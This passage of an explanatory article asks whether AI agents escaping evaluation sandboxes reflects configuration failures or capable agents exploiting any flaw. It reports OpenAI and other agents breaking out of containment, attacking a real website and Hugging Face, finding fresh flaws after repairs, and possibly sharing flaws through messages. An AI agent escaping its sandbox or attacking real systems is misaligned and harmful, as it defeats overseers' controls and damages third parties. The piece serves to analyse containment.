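Many of these incidents look like ordinary configuration failures. Someone left a connection open, didn't pass on a warning or relied on a shutdown system that didn't work. The best evidence for this comes from Irregular's faulty environment, where an OpenAI model also attacked a real website after the same kind of confusion between a fictional target and a real name. Two companies' models made similar mistakes there, which suggests that the environment was a large part of the cause. An expert quoted by Scientific American said the agent that attacked Hugging Face had not invented a wholly new kind of hacking, and that letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

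The other interpretation is that capable agents will find whatever weaknesses exist. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the July incident, but agents got out by combining flaws nobody had known about. When engineers repaired the package service, agents found different flaws almost immediately. The same expert thought the agents stood out for their persistence and their ability to combine several weaknesses. On this view, a list of specific mistakes is misleading because any large computer system contains mistakes and a persistent agent needs only a few.

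The number of runs helps to explain how both readings can be right. Suppose a sandbox has one flaw that an agent finds in one run out of 10,000. In a test with 100 runs, the chance that any agent finds it is about 1%, and the developer will probably conclude that the sandbox is sound. With 30,000 runs, the chance is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.95, or 95%.

The flaw is a configuration failure in both cases, but only the larger test is likely to expose it. A more capable model has the same effect as more runs because it finds the flaw more often. If agents can also leave messages for one another, an agent that finds the flaw can share it with all the others.

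A sealed connection would have stopped Anthropic's cases, so they fit the first reading better. OpenAI's agents repeatedly got past limits that engineers had put in place and then repaired, which fits the second reading better. Neither company's record shows how well a sandbox would contain an agent if its builders assumed from the start that the agent would look for flaws.

Anthropic has since cut back on internet access in its internal evaluations, and OpenAI has done the same in frontier training. That removes many routes, including ones nobody has found. But OpenAI's September agent was already supposed to have no access to the live internet, so the new rule will help only if the barrier that enforces it is stronger than the old filter.
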